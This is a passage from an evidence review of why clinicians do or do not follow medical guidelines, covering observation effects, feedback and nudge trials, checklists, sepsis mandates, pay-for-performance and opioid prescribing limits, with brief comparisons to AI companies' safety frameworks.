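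*Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance* (Hagel, Reischke and colleagues, 2015) found a similar difference in a German intensive care unit. Staff cleaned their hands 21 times an hour with an observer in the room and 8 times an hour during the rest of the shift. The observer recorded 51% adherence to the World Health Organization's rules, and the researchers estimated that unobserved adherence was below 20%. That estimate is rough because the dispensers counted how often staff cleaned their hands but not whether they did so at the right moments. The researchers also couldn't adjust for differences in workload between the observed and unobserved hours.

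The effect is not always this large, so a hospital can't work out its true rate by dividing the auditor's figure by a fixed number. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that adherence at a hospital in São Paulo was 64.7% in front of human observers and 40.3% when only the electronic system was recording. Hagel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adherence rose under observation from 29% to 45%, and from 32% to 89%.

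In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) studied another German intensive care unit, in a hospital that had promoted hand hygiene for years. They compared the same rooms at the same time of day, with and without an observer. Adherence was 70% with an observer, and they estimated that it was about 53% without one. Their own counts suggest a somewhat bigger drop, because staff cleaned their hands 3.9 times per patient per hour when observed and 2.6 times when not. That fall of one third would bring adherence down to about 47%.

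Who is watching seems to matter too. The observer in this study was a student, while a well-known hygiene specialist had regularly recorded hand-cleaning rates of 80% to 85% in the same unit. Hand-cleaning fell back to its old level as soon as the student left. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) also found that the effect of being observed was short-lived.

### Not knowing, not agreeing, not able, not willing

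The jump in hand-cleaning under observation is evidence about staff motives as well as a measurement problem. The staff knew the rule and had hand rub within reach. Rahe and colleagues concluded that more training was unlikely to help people who already knew what to do but did it only when watched. Together with the surveys, this supports distinguishing four reasons for not following a rule.

Clinicians who don't know what a guideline says need better information. In Estonia, 95% of doctors said an easily searchable database would help. Lack of knowledge is the least likely explanation when an AI company departs from its safety framework, because the company wrote it, although individual employees may not have read it.

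When clinicians know a guideline but disagree with it, either they need better evidence or the guideline needs changing. The Dutch GPs who thought some advice did not suit patients with several diseases may well have been right.

Persuasion doesn't help clinicians who agree with a guideline but can't follow it. Cabana and colleagues mention hospitals without an anaesthetist on call around the clock, which may struggle to reduce planned caesareans even if their obstetricians want to. Such hospitals need staff, and a GP who has never treated an overactive thyroid needs training or a specialist to refer patients to.

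Some clinicians know the rule, accept it and could follow it, but don't think it's worth the effort at the time. Even small efforts can add up. In the unit that Hagel and colleagues studied, the rules required staff to clean their hands about 11 times per patient per hour. Changing this behaviour means making compliance easier or increasing the consequences of non-compliance. The Ontario researchers similarly thought that guidelines were unlikely to change practice quickly unless someone added incentives or removed disincentives.

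Surveys are a poor way to distinguish inability from unwillingness. Doctors who say they have no time to counsel smokers may have none, or may prefer to spend it on something else. Observation helps a little, because people who comply when someone is watching show that they can, at least for a couple of hours. It is harder to say whether they could keep it up for a whole shift without neglecting other work.

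## Randomised trials: what changes clinicians' behaviour

Surveys show what clinicians think stops them from following guidelines. Researchers have also run several hundred randomised trials to find out what would change clinicians' behaviour. Most methods of promoting guidelines help a little on average, but a method that works well in one trial may have no effect in another.

### Reminders, printed guidelines and visits

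Grimshaw, Thomas and colleagues (2004), in *Effectiveness and efficiency of guideline dissemination and implementation strategies*, reviewed 235 studies from 1966 to mid-1998, most but not all of them randomised. Care improved at least slightly in 87% of the comparisons that measured whether patients received the recommended treatment. The median improvement across the studies was 10 percentage points, according to a shorter article on the same review, Grimshaw and Eccles (2004), in *Is evidence-based implementation of evidence-based care possible?*

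The table shows results from trials that randomised whole practices or groups of clinicians. A reminder here is a prompt about a particular patient, such as a sticker on the notes or a message on the doctor's screen. Audit and feedback means measuring what clinicians do and reporting it back to them.

| Method | Comparisons | Median improvement (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 14 | 14.1 | −1.0 to 34.0 |
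| Printed material | 4 | 8.1 | 3.6 to 17.0 |
| Audit and feedback | 5 | 7.0 | 1.3 to 16.0 |
| Combined programmes that included visits to clinicians | 13 | 6.0 | −4.0 to 17.4 |

The table is poor evidence for the surprising idea that posting a guideline to doctors works better than sending someone to discuss it with them. Grimshaw and colleagues warned against ranking the methods this way, because different trials tested them on different problems. Researchers may have used the expensive visits mainly for habits that were hard to change. The figure for printed material also rests on only four comparisons. A later review of 45 studies, cited in *Developing a checklist for guideline implementation planning*, concluded that printed material has a small effect when used alone.

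The evidence for reminders is stronger, although in 11 of the 14 comparisons the researchers randomised practices but may have analysed patients as if they were independent. Patients of the same doctor tend to get similar care, so 1,000 patients of ten doctors provide much less information than 1,000 patients of 1,000 doctors. This error would make a result look more certain than it is, but wouldn't systematically make the effect look larger. The three comparisons without it had a median improvement of 20 points, and all three were statistically significant.

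Trials that randomised individual patients found that reminders had a smaller effect, with a median of 5.4 points. This may be because the same doctor treated patients in both groups. A doctor who gets a reminder about one patient may remember the advice when treating a patient in the control group, which would make the reminder look less effective than it is.

Reminders suit clinicians who know and accept a recommendation but forget to follow it. They probably work less well when clinicians get many of them. One GP interviewed by Grimshaw and colleagues said of stickers on patients' notes, "You forget what they're for or start ignoring them".

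Adding more components to a programme did not make it more effective. Few of the studies explained why they had chosen their particular mix, and Grimshaw and colleagues suspected that some researchers had simply tried everything at once. The obvious remedy is to find out what is stopping clinicians and choose a method to match. That seems to help less than one might hope. A Cochrane review, *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* (2026), concluded that tailored strategies probably improve practice slightly. (Cochrane is an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence.)

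### Audit and feedback

The survey of American veterans' hospitals showed that clinicians are poor judges of their own adherence, so telling them their real figures is a natural thing to try. Ivers and Foy (2025), in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, say this method assumes that someone can measure the relevant care quickly and accurately, and that professionals who learn of a shortfall will try to correct it.

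Cochrane's 2003 review of trials of audit and feedback found a median improvement of 7 percentage points, according to *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science*. Its 2012 review, *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues), included 140 trials and found a median of 4.3 points, with the middle half of results between 0.5 and 16. The 2025 update, also titled *Audit and feedback*, included 292 trials and found a median of 2.7 points, with the middle half between 0.0 and 8.6.

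This doesn't prove that feedback has become less effective, because the reviewers changed their methods. The 2012 figure, for example, leaves out trials at high risk of bias and gives more weight to those with more clinicians. But there is no sign that two decades of further trials have produced more effective programmes.

The 2025 update also reports a mean of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), weighted towards larger trials. The large gap between the mean and the median suggests that a minority of programmes worked much better than the rest.

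Suppose a practice has 400 patients with diabetes who should have their feet examined every year, and 240 of them (60%) are examined. A gain of 2.7 points means 11 more patients examined, and a gain of 6.2 points means 25 more. If the practice's result falls in the top quarter, at least 34 more patients are examined, and if it falls in the bottom quarter, there is no gain. Even with 25 more examined, 135 patients would still not be. But in a country with a million such patients, a gain of 2.7 points means 27,000 more people examined, and feedback costs little once the data are already on a computer.

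Both reviews looked for features that went with larger effects. They agreed on most of them.

| Feature | 2012 review | 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Low adherence at the start | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| Source of the feedback | Larger effect from a supervisor or colleague | Larger effect with a local champion whom the clinician knows |
| Standard for comparison | Larger effect with an explicit target | Larger effect with top performers or a benchmark |
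| Plan for what to do next | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| Feedback given more than once | Larger effect | Smaller effect |

The disagreement about repetition is puzzling because most theories of feedback predict that repetition helps. A series of reports showing the same shortfall is harder for clinicians to ignore than a single report. Perhaps researchers repeat feedback mainly for stubborn problems, which would make repetition look ineffective. The same kind of bias could affect every row of the table, because the reviewers compared trials that differed in many other ways.

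The evidence for comparing clinicians with their peers is better. Some trials randomly assigned clinicians to see their own results either alone or with a peer comparison, and Cochrane concluded that these trials favour including the comparison. The choice of peers may also matter. Across trials, comparison with top performers was associated with larger effects, but comparison with the average was not. One possible reason is that many clinicians who are shown the average learn that they are already above it.

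### Signed promises on the wall

Several well-known trials concern antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and most sore throats. These infections are usually viral, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Most doctors know this but many prescribe them anyway, so this is a good area for testing methods that act on motivation.

*Nudging Guideline-Concordant Antibiotic Prescribing* (Meeker, Knight and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of a public promise in five community clinics in Los Angeles. Of the 14 clinicians who took part, seven were randomly assigned to display a large poster in their examination rooms for 12 weeks, and the other seven had no poster. The poster carried the clinician's photograph and signature, explained in English and Spanish why antibiotics don't work against viruses, and gave the clinician's promise to avoid prescribing them when they were likely to do more harm than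 good.

For clinicians with a poster, the share of patients who received an unnecessary antibiotic fell from 43.5% to 33.7%, while in the control group it rose from 42.8% to 52.7%. The difference between the two changes, 19.7 percentage points, is several times the typical effect of feedback.

Half of that difference comes from the rise in the control group. The posters went up during the cold and flu season, so prescribing may have been rising everywhere, in which case the posters both prevented a rise and caused a fall. But each group had only seven clinicians, so an unusual winter for a couple of them could produce much the same result. Only 235 of the trial's 954 patients came in while the posters were up, and the confidence interval runs from 5.8 to 33.0 points. Meeker and colleagues extrapolated to 2.6 million fewer unnecessary prescriptions a year across the United States, but 14 clinicians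 is a small sample for such an estimate.

A doctor could cheat by continuing to prescribe and recording a diagnosis for which antibiotics are appropriate, such as pneumonia, but the trial found no significant change in the mix of diagnoses. There was also no sign of the effect fading over the 12 weeks, though the trial did not follow the clinicians after the posters came down.

Later trials of promises were less encouraging. In England, *Prescriber Commitment Posters to Increase Prudent Antibiotic Prescribing in English General Practice* reports no significant difference in the main analysis between practices with posters in their consulting rooms and practices without. Some secondary analyses favoured a recorded message about antibiotics on the appointment phone line, but running several analyses raises the chance of a false positive. In another trial, researchers asked clinicians to commit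 in advance to avoiding unnecessary scans for back pain, and reminded them on paper during the consultation. According to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, this had a small effect that did not last beyond three months.

Interviews with French GPs suggest one reason a promise can fail. *French general practitioners' and patients' acceptability of a public commitment charter* reports that GPs who had received a charter to display for a year thought its content was relevant, but few felt that it publicly committed them to anything. The charter hung in the waiting room, where patients did not always read it and doctors could forget it. In Los Angeles, the promise was in the room where the doctor decided what to prescribe, with the patient there. An AI company's safety framework is also a public promise, but the public is not present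 when the company decides whether to release a model.

### Peer comparison and written justification

The Los Angeles researchers and others then ran a much larger trial, published in 2016 as *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. It covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and lasted 18 months. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive none, some or all of three interventions.

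In the first, clinicians received regular emails comparing their rate of unnecessary prescribing with that of the best performers and learned whether they were a "top performer". In the second, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections was asked to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. A clinician who left the box empty could still prescribe, but the record would show that no justification was given. The third was an on-screen list of alternative treatments, and its effect was not statistically significant.

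*Making better antibiotic prescribing decisions*, from the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center, reports that unnecessary antibiotic prescribing fell by 81% with peer comparison (from 19.9% of visits to 3.7%) and by 77% with written justification (from 23.2% to 5.2%). These percentages don't account for the control group, where unnecessary prescribing also fell by 11 percentage points, from 24.1% to 13.1%. After subtracting that fall, the estimated effect was about 5 percentage points for peer comparison and 7 for justification. These are still good results, since 5 to 7 fewer patients in every hundred received an unnecessary antibiotic.

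The controls may have improved because all the clinicians had received training on the guidelines, or because they knew their prescribing was being studied. Whatever the reason, a before-and-after study of the same practices would have overstated the effect of peer comparison about threefold.

*Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care 12 Months After Stopping Interventions* (Linder et al., 2017) reports how prescribing in the practices changed over that year. Among clinicians who had been required to justify their prescriptions, the rate of unnecessary prescribing rose from about 6% to 10%, close to the control group's 12%. Among those who had received peer comparisons, it rose from about 5% to 6%, well below the control group's rate. A prompt on the screen works only while it is there, much as the hospital staff in the previous section cleaned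 their hands more only while someone was watching. Peer comparison may have had a more lasting effect because some clinicians came to see themselves as careful prescribers.

### Letters to high prescribers

A health service would also like to influence doctors who would never volunteer for a trial. Hallsworth and colleagues (2016) tested a way to do this in *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics in general practice*. From 1,581 English practices whose antibiotic prescribing was in the highest fifth for their area, they randomly chose about half to receive a letter from England's chief medical officer. The letter told GPs that 80% of local practices prescribed fewer antibiotics per head than theirs, and suggested some simple ways to prescribe less.

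Over the next six months, practices that got the letter had 127.0 antibiotic items dispensed per 1,000 patients, 3.3% fewer than the 131.3 at practices that didn't. For a practice with 7,000 patients, that is 889 items over the winter instead of 919. The researchers estimated a reduction of about 73,000 items across all the practices that received the letter.

*Nudge strategies to improve healthcare providers’ implementation of evidence-based guidelines* notes that the trial had a two-by-two design. The trial therefore also tested leaflets and posters aimed at patients in the same practices, but these made no significant difference.

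The letter had a much smaller effect than the Los Angeles posters, but the evidence for its effect is much better. The trial included practices whether or not they were interested in the subject, and it was large enough to detect a small change. It counted all antibiotic prescriptions, including necessary ones, so unnecessary prescriptions could have fallen by a larger percentage. The main result covers only six months, so it doesn't show how long the effect of a single letter lasts. The health authorities kept using the message, and *Using text and charts to provide social norm feedback to general practices* describes later national trials of different versions, including one with a bar chart.

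### An ambitious programme with little effect

A Dutch programme to promote the national guideline on back pain changed very little, despite a lot of effort. The guideline advises GPs not to send patients with ordinary back pain for scans routinely, and to ask about stress, work and other factors that can make the pain last. *Effectiveness of a multifaceted implementation strategy compared to usual care* (Suman, Schaafsma and colleagues, 2018) tested the programme at 25 practices in Amsterdam. The programme offered GPs training alongside physiotherapists and occupational physicians, as well as educational material and a website. Patients got videos, exercises and a social media forum.

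The researchers introduced the programme to the practices in random order and compared those that got it first with those still waiting. They examined records of 5,130 contacts with the patients of 53 GPs. The two groups' records came from different months, so the comparison is weaker than in an ordinary randomised trial.

| Share of contacts | Programme: before → after | Usual care: before → after |
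|---|---|---|
| Referral to any specialist | 12% → 8% | 9% → 8% |
| Request for a scan or X-ray | 14% → 11% | 12% → 11% |
| Psychological and social factors recorded | 4% → 4% | 4% → 4% |
| Work-related factors recorded | 5% → 5% | 6% → 5% |

Only referrals to neurologists improved significantly more with the programme. They fell from 7% to 4% in the programme group and stayed at 4% in the other group. That could easily be chance, since the researchers tested about ten measures and the programme group started with an unusually high rate.

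Suman and colleagues pointed out that referral rates were already low, which left little room for improvement. That is a fair point about referrals and scans, but it doesn't explain why GPs went on recording psychological factors in only 4% of contacts. Perhaps they asked about stress without writing it down, but even then the programme failed to change what they recorded.

For specialist referrals, the programme group improved by 3 points more than the other group. That is about the median effect in the feedback trials, so the study may have been too small to detect a typical effect, but its results make a large one unlikely.

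### Why effects are small and uneven

Feedback can fail at several points before it changes a patient's care. A clinician has to read the report, believe it, decide to act, be able to act, and remember to do so with the next patient. Suppose each step happens 70% of the time, independently of the others. All five then happen only 17% of the time (0.7^5). If 40% of patients were missing out on a treatment, feedback would get it to 17% of them, a gain of about 7 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a sensible programme can produce an average result without any major fault.

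Clinicians also have limited time for improvement projects. One GP told Grimshaw and colleagues that a practice could manage at most two new guidelines a year. Ivers and Foy write that clinicians have limited capacity to engage with feedback and that doctors respond to it according to their own beliefs about good care, which makes a report on something they consider unimportant easy to ignore.

The effects vary widely, partly because a single label covers very different programmes. "Audit and feedback" can mean one letter or a monthly meeting with a respected colleague, and the 2025 update counted 48 techniques for changing behaviour within its trials. The problems that programmes try to solve also differ. Feedback can help doctors who overestimate their performance, but it won't give them more time or a specialist to refer patients to. No method can raise compliance much where nearly everyone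 already follows the recommendation.

Chance widens the spread further, because small trials produce some very large and some negative results even when the true effect is the same everywhere. It would therefore be a mistake to copy the most successful trial's method and expect the same result. *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions* notes that about a quarter of the feedback programmes in the 2012 review had fairly large benefits, while another quarter had no effect or a negative one.

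### Why most trials measure behaviour

Patients care more about their health than about whether their doctor follows a guideline, but few trials can measure an effect on health. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death from 10% to 8%, and feedback raises the share of patients who get it from 60% to 64.3%, the median gain in the 2012 review. The death rate among all the patients then falls from 8.80% to about 8.71%. A trial would need about 2,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the change in prescribing, but about 1.7 million in each group to have the same chance of detecting the change in deaths. It would need even more if it randomised practices instead of individual patients.

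Unsurprisingly, the 2012 review found only six trials that reported yes-or-no results for patients' health and were not at high risk of bias. Their median change was −0.4 percentage points, with the middle half of results between −1.3 and 1.6. Ivers and colleagues rated this evidence as low quality, and it is too weak to show whether feedback helps patients slightly or not at all.

Measuring behaviour is a reasonable substitute for measuring patients' health when earlier trials have shown that the recommended treatment works, because treating more patients should then improve their health. But only 3% of the studies in the 2004 review clearly used guidelines based on good evidence, and for 94% the quality of the evidence was unclear. Some of those programmes may therefore have led doctors to do things that don't help patients.

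A large change in behaviour can also produce a small change in health even when the advice is sound. In one trial in that review, researchers gave doctors nicotine gum for their patients. The share of patients who said their doctor had mentioned smoking rose by 39 percentage points, but the share who had stopped smoking a year later rose by only half a point. If counselling adds only 2 points to the share of smokers who quit, the expected rise would be 39% of that, or about 0.8 points, which is close to the trial's result.

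## Before-and-after studies: guidelines turned into checklists, payments and laws

Most of the trials in the previous section tested ways of persuading clinicians, and the usual gain was a few percentage points. Governments, insurers and journals have also tried to give recommendations more force by making hospitals report on compliance, paying for it or writing the recommendations into law. They usually do this for everyone at once, so researchers have no control group and must compare results before and after the change, which can be badly misleading.

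### The surgical safety checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization published guidelines for safe surgery. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues turned them into a 19-item checklist in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009). The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms who the patient is and checks that nobody has left a sponge inside.

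The researchers tried the checklist in eight hospitals, in places as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania, and deaths fell by almost half. Health systems adopted it quickly. *Checking in on the Checklist* (Buissonniere, 2019) reports that almost 90% of operating rooms in highly developed countries had it by 2019.

From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked each hospital when it had started using the checklist. They compared operations in the three-month period ending three months before that date with operations in the three-month period beginning three months after it.

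| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Adherence | Six measured safety steps all done: 34% → 57% | Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

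The fall in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. The checklist may well have saved some lives, but the data are not consistent with anything close to a halving of deaths.

Several of the checklist's supporters blamed the way Ontario had introduced it. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, thought the most likely explanation was that the hospitals had not really used it. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, quotes him as saying that "gaming the system is universal". He also thought three months was too short to see an effect.

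Bryce Taylor, who had helped lead the original study's Toronto site, made similar points with three colleagues in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* Nobody audited the hospitals' figures, and some surgeons had needed repeated reminders to take the checklist seriously, even at Urbach's own hospital. Taylor and colleagues also worried that the many minor operations in the data would hide a benefit for sicker patients. Their concern is reasonable, but deaths among patients who stayed in hospital fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not significant either.

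One of their arguments was wrong because it misinterpreted a P value. The P value for deaths was 0.07, which they took to mean they could be 93% confident that 70 people had died because hospitals did not use the checklist. A P value of 0.07 means that if the checklist did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, which doesn't tell us the probability that the checklist works.

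In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) replied that critics were attacking a method those same critics had accepted when it gave a better result. Few of the critics had considered that the checklist might not do much. Many of its items, such as checking the patient's identity, had been standard practice in North American hospitals for years, so it is hard to see how repeating them could prevent half of all deaths.

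The original study's figures support this doubt. At one of the eight hospitals, staff took all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after they adopted the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork or chance could explain the drop, or staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study. The overall result held whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, but when none was there, the teams filled in the study's forms themselves.

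Urbach and Justin Dimick debated this again with Haynes and Atul Gawande in *Is WHO’s surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Haynes and Gawande cited Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by 39% during a well-supported national safety programme, with no such fall among patients who had no surgery. They also cited South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary training programme and did not fall in the same way elsewhere. Urbach and Dimick answered that South Carolina as a whole saw no effect, and that hospitals that finish a demanding programme differ from those that don't.

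Results from a Dutch hospital show how serious this selection effect can be. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, those whose teams completed all of it were much less likely to die, but those whose teams skipped it had 57% higher odds of death. Skipping the checklist can't explain that increase, because the earlier patients were treated without one too. More likely, teams skipped it in emergencies, when patients were already at high risk.

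The only randomised trial that Urbach and Dimick knew of covered two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths, and it left out patients in the checklist group whose teams had not complied. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. A modest benefit seems quite plausible, particularly with training. But the Ontario study can't show whether the checklist failed because it doesn't work or because teams didn't use it properly.

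### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Central venous catheters are tubes that carry drugs into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along them. In the Keystone project, Pronovost and colleagues (2006) worked with intensive care units in Michigan on a few simple precautions, such as washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months, according to the abstract quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* At those rates, a unit with ten catheters in use every day would go from about 28 infections a year to about 5.

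England copied the project between 2009 and 2011 under the name Matching Michigan. Infections in adult units fell by 60%, though *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that units varied a lot in how they detected and reported them. The programme started in different groups of units at different times, so Bion and colleagues (2013) could compare units that had started with units that had not, which a simple before-and-after study cannot do. Infections were already falling in units that had not yet started, and the fall did not speed up after the training. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider decline in hospital infections.

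Researchers also visited 19 English units, 17 of which took part in the programme. *Explaining Matching Michigan* reports that in 11 of those 17, the main or only response was to set up a system to collect data. The researchers saw staff using the recommended precautions in every unit they observed, including the two outside the programme. Many units therefore probably changed little because they were already doing most of what the programme recommended, rather than because they were complying only symbolically.

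Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2011) attributed a fairly small part of the Michigan project's success to the checklist itself. In their account, units joined partly because others had, and regular meetings and calls then turned them into a community whose members cared what the others thought. Leaders persuaded staff that infections were preventable failures, when many had seen them as an unavoidable part of intensive care. Each unit also saw its own infection rate regularly, which made poor results hard to ignore.

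This explanation is plausible and fits the evidence that feedback works better with a local champion and a comparison with peers. But the researchers developed it afterwards, and two of them had helped to run the project. *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery*, by Roybal, Tsao and colleagues, notes that a later Michigan programme for surgery did not reduce complications or deaths. A method that succeeds in one part of a hospital may therefore not transfer to another, even within the same state.

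### New York's sepsis regulations

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2012 it killed Rory Staunton, a 12-year-old New Yorker who had cut his arm in gym class, after a paediatrician and an emergency department both missed the signs. *Reducing the burden of preventable deaths from sepsis in Canada* recounts that his parents, who had good political connections, campaigned for new rules. In 2013 New York State required every hospital to adopt a sepsis protocol and report its results.

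The protocols set deadlines for following treatment guidelines. According to *Time to treatment and mortality for clinical sepsis subtypes*, staff had three hours to measure lactate in the blood, take blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. Within six hours, they also had to give some patients fluids and drugs to raise their blood pressure.

*Decoding Sepsis* summarises the state's figures for 91,357 patients at 183 hospitals over 27 months. The share of patients who received everything on the three-hour list rose from 53.4% to 64.7%, and the death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell from 28.8% to 24.4%.

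The extra patients who got the full three-hour treatment can't account for all of that fall. They made up 11.3% of the total, so to produce the whole 4.4-point fall, the treatment would have had to cut their risk of dying by about 39 percentage points, which is more than the average patient's whole risk. Hospitals may also have treated other patients faster without completing the list. But part of the fall may have come from counting more mild cases. Suppose a group of hospitals recognises 1,000 cases of sepsis, and 290 of the patients die. If the hospitals look harder the next year and find 200 milder cases as well, 10 of them fatal, the death rate falls from 29% to 25% without any improvement in treatment. Adjusting for severity removes some of this bias but probably not all.

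Kahn and colleagues (2019) therefore compared New York with four states that had no such regulations. The hospital death rate fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states, so the states without regulations improved about two thirds as much as New York. After adjusting for differences between patients and for earlier trends, they estimated that New York's death rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than it would have been without the regulations. This is the best evidence among the six cases that a mandate saved lives, though New York began with a higher death rate and so had more room to improve.

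Hospitals can also lower their in-hospital death rate by sending dying patients elsewhere. *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality at US Safety-Net and Non–Safety-Net Hospitals* warns that transfers shift deaths from one hospital's record to another site's. This is a problem for New York, which publishes in-hospital rates and uses them to identify good and bad performers.

A similar national measure had less success. In late 2015 the US government began collecting data on how often hospitals completed a list of sepsis treatments. Kempker, Kramer and colleagues (2019) report in *State-level hospital compliance* that 87% of hospitals submitted data in the first published results, for 2017, but their average compliance with the whole list was 49%. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* found no change in the death rate among patients with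 suspected sepsis, which was 20.3% before the measure and 20.4% after it. New York may have done better because its hospitals had to adopt protocols and publish death rates, but the New York and national studies also defined their patients differently.

### Paying general practitioners for results

In April 2004 Britain's health service began paying general practices for meeting targets under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. According to *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, the scheme started with 66 indicators of clinical care and 56 of practice organisation. A practice earned more, for example, if it controlled the blood pressure of a larger share of its patients with diabetes.

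Most practices soon earned nearly the maximum, but that was not strong evidence of better care. Care for some of these conditions was already improving, and *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* notes that evaluations which ignore earlier trends typically find larger benefits from payment schemes. An earlier review, *The role of the Quality and Outcomes Framework*, found no convincing evidence that the scheme improved care or outcomes for people with long-term conditions.

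Practices could also leave some patients out of the calculation, for example those who refused treatment. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with a condition and treats 72 of them properly. If it excludes ten of the others, its score rises from 72% to 80%, although no patient is better off. The 2017 review cites evidence that higher targets led practices to exclude more patients. Doctors need to be able to exclude patients for whom a treatment is unsuitable, but the doctors who decided on the exclusions also received the money.

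In 2014 the health service in England stopped paying for performance on some indicators but kept paying for others. Minchin and colleagues (2018) found that recorded performance fell immediately on all twelve withdrawn indicators they studied and changed little where payment continued. The largest fall, about 62 percentage points, was in recorded lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure. Recorded laboratory tests, whose results enter the patient's record automatically, fell much less.

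Doctors may have stopped giving the advice, or kept giving it but stopped recording it. Some may never have given as much advice as they recorded. Doctors also ordered somewhat fewer laboratory tests, but these falls were smaller, which suggests that much of the change, though not all, was in what they recorded.

Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016 while England kept most of it, so researchers could use England as a comparison group. Scottish performance fell relative to England's on most of the measures they examined. The drop was largest for tasks such as writing care plans for patients with mental illness, and smaller but still substantial for blood pressure control. The blood pressure result suggests that the scheme affected care as well as paperwork, although some of that drop may reflect practices taking fewer measurements.

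Performance held up better when practices moved to another scheme. In one part of east London, 29 of 36 practices left the QOF for a locally designed scheme that also paid for good care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, found only a small fall in their recorded performance compared with the seven that stayed. The size of the fall is uncertain because the comparison group was so small and its practices had all chosen to stay.

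### How advice on opioids became a limit

In the other cases, the people who turned recommendations into checklists, payments or laws mostly wanted clinicians to follow the original advice. With opioids, they turned cautious advice into measures the guideline had not recommended.

In March 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a US public health agency, published a voluntary guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to reassess the benefits and risks before raising a patient's daily dose to the equivalent of 50 milligrams of morphine, and to avoid raising it to 90 milligrams or carefully justify doing so. The guideline also included some advice on acute pain, such as pain after an injury. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* quotes its advice that three days' supply or less "will often be sufficient" and that more than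 seven days' "will rarely be needed".

Insurers soon began to enforce numbers like these. *Commercial and public payer opioid analgesic prescribing policies* describes one public and seven commercial insurers. The public insurer set a daily limit of 45 units in the month the guideline came out, so it had probably been planning one already. Three commercial insurers set limits of 50 units over the next two and a half years, one of them only for short-acting drugs, and the other four had limits of 90 or more. The study itself calls the federal advice a "daily limit" of 50 units.

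State legislators mostly wrote the advice on acute pain into law, although the guideline was mainly about chronic pain. By mid-2017, 23 states had limited prescriptions or authorised others to do so, and in all but four of them the laws covered only acute pain, according to *Opioids and Chronic Pain*. *Changes in Postpartum Opioid Prescribing After Implementation of State Opioid Prescribing Limits* counts 36 states whose limits for adults took effect between July 2016 and January 2019. Most of these states capped prescriptions at seven days' supply, which turned the guideline's statement about what patients rarely need into a legal limit.

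The critical review also argues that the guideline had its greatest effect by convincing hospitals and clinics that they could be sued if their doctors departed from it. The review calls this an impression and could find no systematic study of the question. The claim is plausible because an organisation worried about lawsuits can check a number much more easily than a doctor's judgement.

Opioid prescribing had been falling since 2012. *State-to-State Variation in Opioid Dispensing Changes* cites several evaluations that found it fell faster after the CDC published its prescribing guideline in 2016. But these evaluations can't easily separate the guideline's effect from the effects of the laws and insurance policies that followed, or of growing alarm about overdoses.

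The legal limits themselves may have had little effect on opioid prescribing after surgery. *Association of State Opioid Duration Limits With Postoperative Opioid Prescribing* found a small reduction in Massachusetts and none in Connecticut. A seven-day limit still allowed up to 84 tablets of a common opioid, far more than surgeons typically prescribed before the laws, so they could usually comply without prescribing less. Doctors could also make exceptions.

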